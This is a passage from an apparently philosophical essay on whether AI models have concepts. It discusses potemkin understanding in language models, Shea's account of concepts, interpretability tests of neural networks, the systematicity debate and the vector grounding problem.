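We would be astonished by a physics student with a record like that. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, give a precise account of why. They treat an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that marks each possible use of the concept as right or wrong. The correct interpretation is *f*\*, and *F*ₕ is the set of interpretations that people might have. A good exam consists of a small set of questions *S* for which

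if *f* ∈ *F*ₕ and *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*\*.

In other words, nobody with a typically human misunderstanding could get all of *S* right. This works because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a teacher can detect the mistake with a few questions. A machine's misunderstandings may lie outside *F*ₕ, in which case it can pass the exam without having the correct interpretation. Brooks's warning about inferring competence from performance is a less formal version of the same point.

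Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven language models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined them correctly 94.2% of the time. But on the concepts they had defined correctly, they failed 40% of the tasks that involved producing an example and 40% of those that involved editing one. They also misclassified a little over a quarter of the examples they were given, where guessing would get half wrong. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to complete a poem in it, and then correctly answered that its words didn't rhyme.

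These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones probably have lower error rates. The argument also assumes that a person who can define a concept can use it, but most teachers have met pupils who can recite a definition and can't apply it. Still, the point about exams doesn't depend on the exact figures. *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026), a talk about more recent models, also argues that their pattern of successes and failures is unlike that of any naturally intelligent system.

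Uneven scores still don't prove that a model has several unconnected representations of balls. It might have one good representation and fail a test because its image encoder lost a few millimetres of precision, or because it can't turn what it has worked out into a movement. Human goalkeepers are also better at some ball tasks than others. We need a clearer idea of what it means for one concept to serve several abilities.

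### Shea's plug-and-play concepts

Shea (2024), in *Concepts at the Interface*, offers an account of this for people. In his account, the mind has special-purpose systems, such as those that simulate movements, map places and estimate how rewarding an outcome would be. Each holds information in a form that suits its job but limits what it can represent. A mental picture of a ball has to show a ball of some size in some place, so it can't represent the bare fact that somebody owns one. Step-by-step reasoning doesn't have these limits, but it lacks the detailed feel for rolling and bouncing that comes from experience.

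For Shea, a concept connects the two. It is a mental label that a thinker can hold in working memory and combine with almost any other. Each label also gives access to stored information, some of it in the special-purpose systems. When the thinker combines labels, the retrieved information forms a model of the situation, from which the thinker can draw conclusions. Shea's example is a skiing crab in a graduation gown. Most people can work out what it is doing with its claws, although nobody has seen one.

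Suppose someone wonders whether a football would fit through a cat flap. The two labels bring up what a football and a cat flap look like, and the visual system compares them. The result is an ordinary thought, that the ball won't fit, from which the person can conclude that the missing ball must still be in the kitchen. The person doesn't have to put the steps in between into words or concepts. Shea's own example is whether a chair will fit in a car.

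On this account, the concept is the label, not the information it brings up on a given occasion. The label brings up a ball's size when someone is thinking about cat flaps, and its bounce when they are thinking about a catch. So the woman who grew up with cloth balls didn't need a new concept when she first saw a rubber one, because she could keep the label and add to the information stored under it.

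The account also explains what the soccer robots lack. B-Human's engineers connected a detector to a friction model, but the robot can use that connection only to predict where the ball will go. It can't combine its ball signal with concepts such as "borrowed" or "too soft" and work out what follows. Shea thinks people are special because they combine special-purpose systems with long chains of reasoning. Other animals have the first and computers can do the second, but neither, "at least for now", links the two as flexibly as people do.

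In *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, Shea responds to a commentary by Sarah Fisher. He says that current chatbots built on language models differ deeply from people because they seem to have no map of space and no system for simulating movements. He doesn't conclude that they have no concepts, because he thinks we can define the word in several useful ways. Young children, some computer systems and perhaps some animals have concepts if a concept only has to be freely recombinable, but far fewer do if it also has to draw on special-purpose systems in a shared workspace. He allows that pictures, video or a robot controller might supply some of what chatbots lack.

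A multimodal model in a robot has more of the parts on Shea's list than a chatbot does, but the parts also have to work together in the right way. A person who imagines the ball at the cat flap learns something new from the simulation. The video generators in the Flip Test needed the prompt to state the outcome. The best of them could then usually illustrate it, but that is little use for working out what will happen.

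One way to look for a shared concept is to supply a new fact and see how many responses it changes. A person who learns that a football is full of sand will expect a smaller bounce, brace before lifting it and stop a child from heading it. A chatbot can describe all these responses. It would be more impressive if telling a robot about the sand also changed how it gripped the ball, without anybody having trained it on that case. Trisk, the MIT robot from 2008, did something similar when it was told that an apple was heavy and moved the block instead, but its programmers had built in the connection between the word and the plan.

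### Looking for concepts inside a network

Researchers can't always tell from a model's behaviour which representation produced it, so they also look inside the model. Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, turned some of Fodor's requirements for concepts into four tests. They made pictures of simple shapes in 18 classes with invented names. Each class combined one of three layouts (horizontal, vertical or ring), one of three shapes (rectangle, oval or polygon) and one of two edges (clean or fuzzy). A "dax", for example, consists of clean-edged ovals in a horizontal layout. A "blick" differs from it only in shape, and a "surp" only in layout.

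Of the five image networks tested, two came from CLIP, one had been trained on ImageNet, and two had no training before being given the study's pictures.

| Test | What the network has to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | Give the right label when only a relevant feature changes | Passed, with about 98% correct |
| Type identity | Represent "vertical" in the same way for ovals and rectangles | Passed, with about 75% correct in the harder version |
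| Modularity | Keep shape and edge intact when researchers remove layout | Largely passed |
| Causal role | Stop telling layouts apart when researchers remove layout | All five failed |

The last two tests depend on removing one feature from the network's internal vector *z*. In the simplest case, researchers find the direction *w*, a vector of length one, that best separates pictures with the feature from pictures without it, and then subtract that part of *z*:

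*z*′ = *z* − (*w* · *z*) *w*

After Lovering and Pavlick removed layout from the vector, a simple classifier could no longer recover the layout but could usually still recover the shape and the edge. They then used the altered vector to label the picture, and the network still distinguished the layouts far better than chance. If the label had depended on the part they removed, the network should have confused a dax with a surp while still telling a dax from a blick.

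So a network may contain a clear representation of a feature without using it to produce answers. If the same is true of balls, finding "round" inside a model wouldn't show that the model uses roundness when it marks a ball. But the result may be due to the removal method, which took out only one direction, and only information that a simple classifier can use. When Lovering and Pavlick removed more, the networks got worse at everything. They suggest that better tools might give a different result, and their test can't show whether the flaw is in the network or in the tool.

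In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) argues that both kinds of evidence are necessary. Part of a network represents a concept only if it becomes active for instances of the concept and if removing or altering it changes the concept's role in the network's predictions. By this standard, he finds the evidence for concepts in single units very weak. One well-known method compares the region of a picture that activates a unit with the region where people see, for example, an airplane. It uses intersection over union, the measure engineers use for boxes, but counts an overlap of just 0.04 as a match. In one network, up to 37 units matched "airplane". Removing units that matched a class reduced performance on that class by only about 8% on average.

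The networks in those experiments were image classifiers from the 2010s, so the figures don't show how current models store what they learn. A network may also have a representation of balls even if it is spread over thousands of units.

Researchers also have to decide how to label the directions they find. To find a direction for "basketball", they supply pictures with and without basketballs. Freiesleben points out that if the basketballs are the only orange objects in the set, the direction may stand for the color orange. The researchers would then have the same difficulty the AIBO had with ripe oranges. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, adds that a network may be responding to "a shiny tube with horizontal bars" where we see a plane. Even if a network picks out the right objects, which philosophers call a concept's extension, that does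 not settle what the concept means.

Räz sees some evidence that networks learn more than extensions. A network trained to label whole scenes apparently developed something like a plane detector, even though planes were not among its labels, because planes are a good clue to airfields and hangars. If so, it learned a connection between planes and hangars, which is a small part of what Brandom would call inferential role. Räz recommends combining several methods and using artificial pictures, in which the researcher controls what varies. Such pictures could also help test whether a detector distinguishes balls from other orange or round things.

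### New combinations of old parts

Shea's labels, like the concepts that satisfy Evans's Generality Constraint, have to combine freely. In 1988, Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks do not explain this ability. Anyone who can understand "John saw Mary" can also understand "Mary saw John". A system with separate symbols for John, Mary and seeing can understand the second sentence without further learning, whereas a network could in principle learn either sentence without the other.

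Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni announced in 2023 that they had met the systematicity challenge with a network trained on many small artificial languages. In these languages, some words stand for coloured discs and others for operations. If "fep" means a blue disc and "blicket" means "three times", then "fep blicket" means three blue discs. The network receives a few examples, including one new colour word on its own, and has to interpret that word in new combinations. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, disagree that this meets the challenge.

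Goodale and Mascarenhas tried 100 random instructions with every possible pairing of words and colours. The network was always right on 51 of them and never right on 25. On another instruction, it was right 62% of the time when the new colour was green but only 16% when it was yellow, though the colour should make no difference. It could learn to repeat something two to eight times, as in its training, but not one or nine times. A robot with the same weakness might be able to put the ball behind the cup but not the cup behind the ball, or do both only when the ball is red.

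This was a small network trained for one task, so we can infer little from its mistakes about large multimodal models. We also don't know how people would do on the new instructions, although Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly doubt that people would fail in the same way.

Fodor and Pylyshyn have another argument that applies to networks of any size. In a language with only four sentences, *aRa*, *aRb*, *bRa* and *bRb*, a system could behave perfectly by storing all four as a list. But they wanted an explanation of why no human mind has only some of the four, and neither the list nor a network's good behaviour provides one.

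That seems right about the original challenge, but having a concept may require less. Evans required only that a thinker be able to form the recombined thoughts, not that its design guarantee this ability. If a multimodal model could handle any sensible combination of "ball" with its other concepts, it would be odd to deny that it has the concept of a ball because its engineers couldn't prove in advance that it would handle them. Goodale and Mascarenhas's results are a good reason to test a model on many small variations before believing that it can do this.

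### Are the vectors about balls?

Even freely recombinable vectors might be about nothing at all. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this the vector grounding problem, a version of Harnad's symbol grounding problem for networks that compute with vectors. They separate five things that people mean by "grounding", which connect a representation to:

- things in the world (referential grounding);
- perception and movement (sensorimotor);
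- other words (relational);
- what the people in a conversation mutually understand (communicative);
- facts in a store of knowledge (epistemic).

Only referential grounding solves the problem, they argue, because the others connect representations to more representations.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model which takes in pictures isn't necessarily better off than one that has only text. In their thought experiment, engineers fit millions of people at birth with a brain implant that records everything they sense and do, then train a network to predict how the recordings continue. The network would connect the word "ball" with how balls look, how they sound and what it takes to kick one. But it would still have only recordings, and nothing so far explains why its vectors are about balls and not just about patterns in the recordings.

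Like teleological theories of content, their answer requires a state to carry information about balls and to have acquired that function through learning or selection. Training on pictures is neither necessary nor sufficient to meet these conditions. They conclude that some language models trained only on text can meet them, especially after reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. This is plausible if people give higher ratings to true answers, since training then favours weights that produce true answers about balls over weights that merely produce likely text.

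*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument achieves if it isn't evidence that a model understands language. Coelho Mollo and Millière say explicitly that they aren't claiming understanding. If their more modest claim is right, a model can itself be mistaken about balls, and not just produce sentences that people find mistaken. The capacity to be mistaken in this way is worth having, but a ball detector may have it too.

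A related argument is based on what a system is for. GPT-3 was built to continue text, so it arguably had to represent only words and the patterns they form. A medical chatbot is meant to reach the right diagnosis, and it can't do that reliably without representing rashes and headaches. Similarly, a chatbot that helps schools choose sports equipment would have to represent balls. It could then share our concept of a ball as Burge's patient shares his doctor's concept of arthritis, by using the common word and accepting correction from people who know better. The chatbot has never touched a ball, but Burge's patient could think about arthritis despite understanding it incompletely.

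Language models and chatbots are less distinct now than this argument implies. Companies build today's chatbots by further training language models to give helpful and accurate answers. By the argument's own standard, this training should give the chatbots functions that concern the world as well as words, so it counts in favour of their having concepts like ours.

The clearest difference between a chatbot and a detector is that a chatbot can accept correction. If someone tells a multimodal model that the white thing by the goalpost is a painted disc, the model can withdraw its claim that the thing is a ball and its prediction that the thing would roll, without changing what it says about balls in general. Unless the program keeps notes, the correction usually lasts only for that conversation, because the model's weights stay fixed. But a person with severe amnesia might also forget about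 the disc by the next day, and would still have the concept of a ball.
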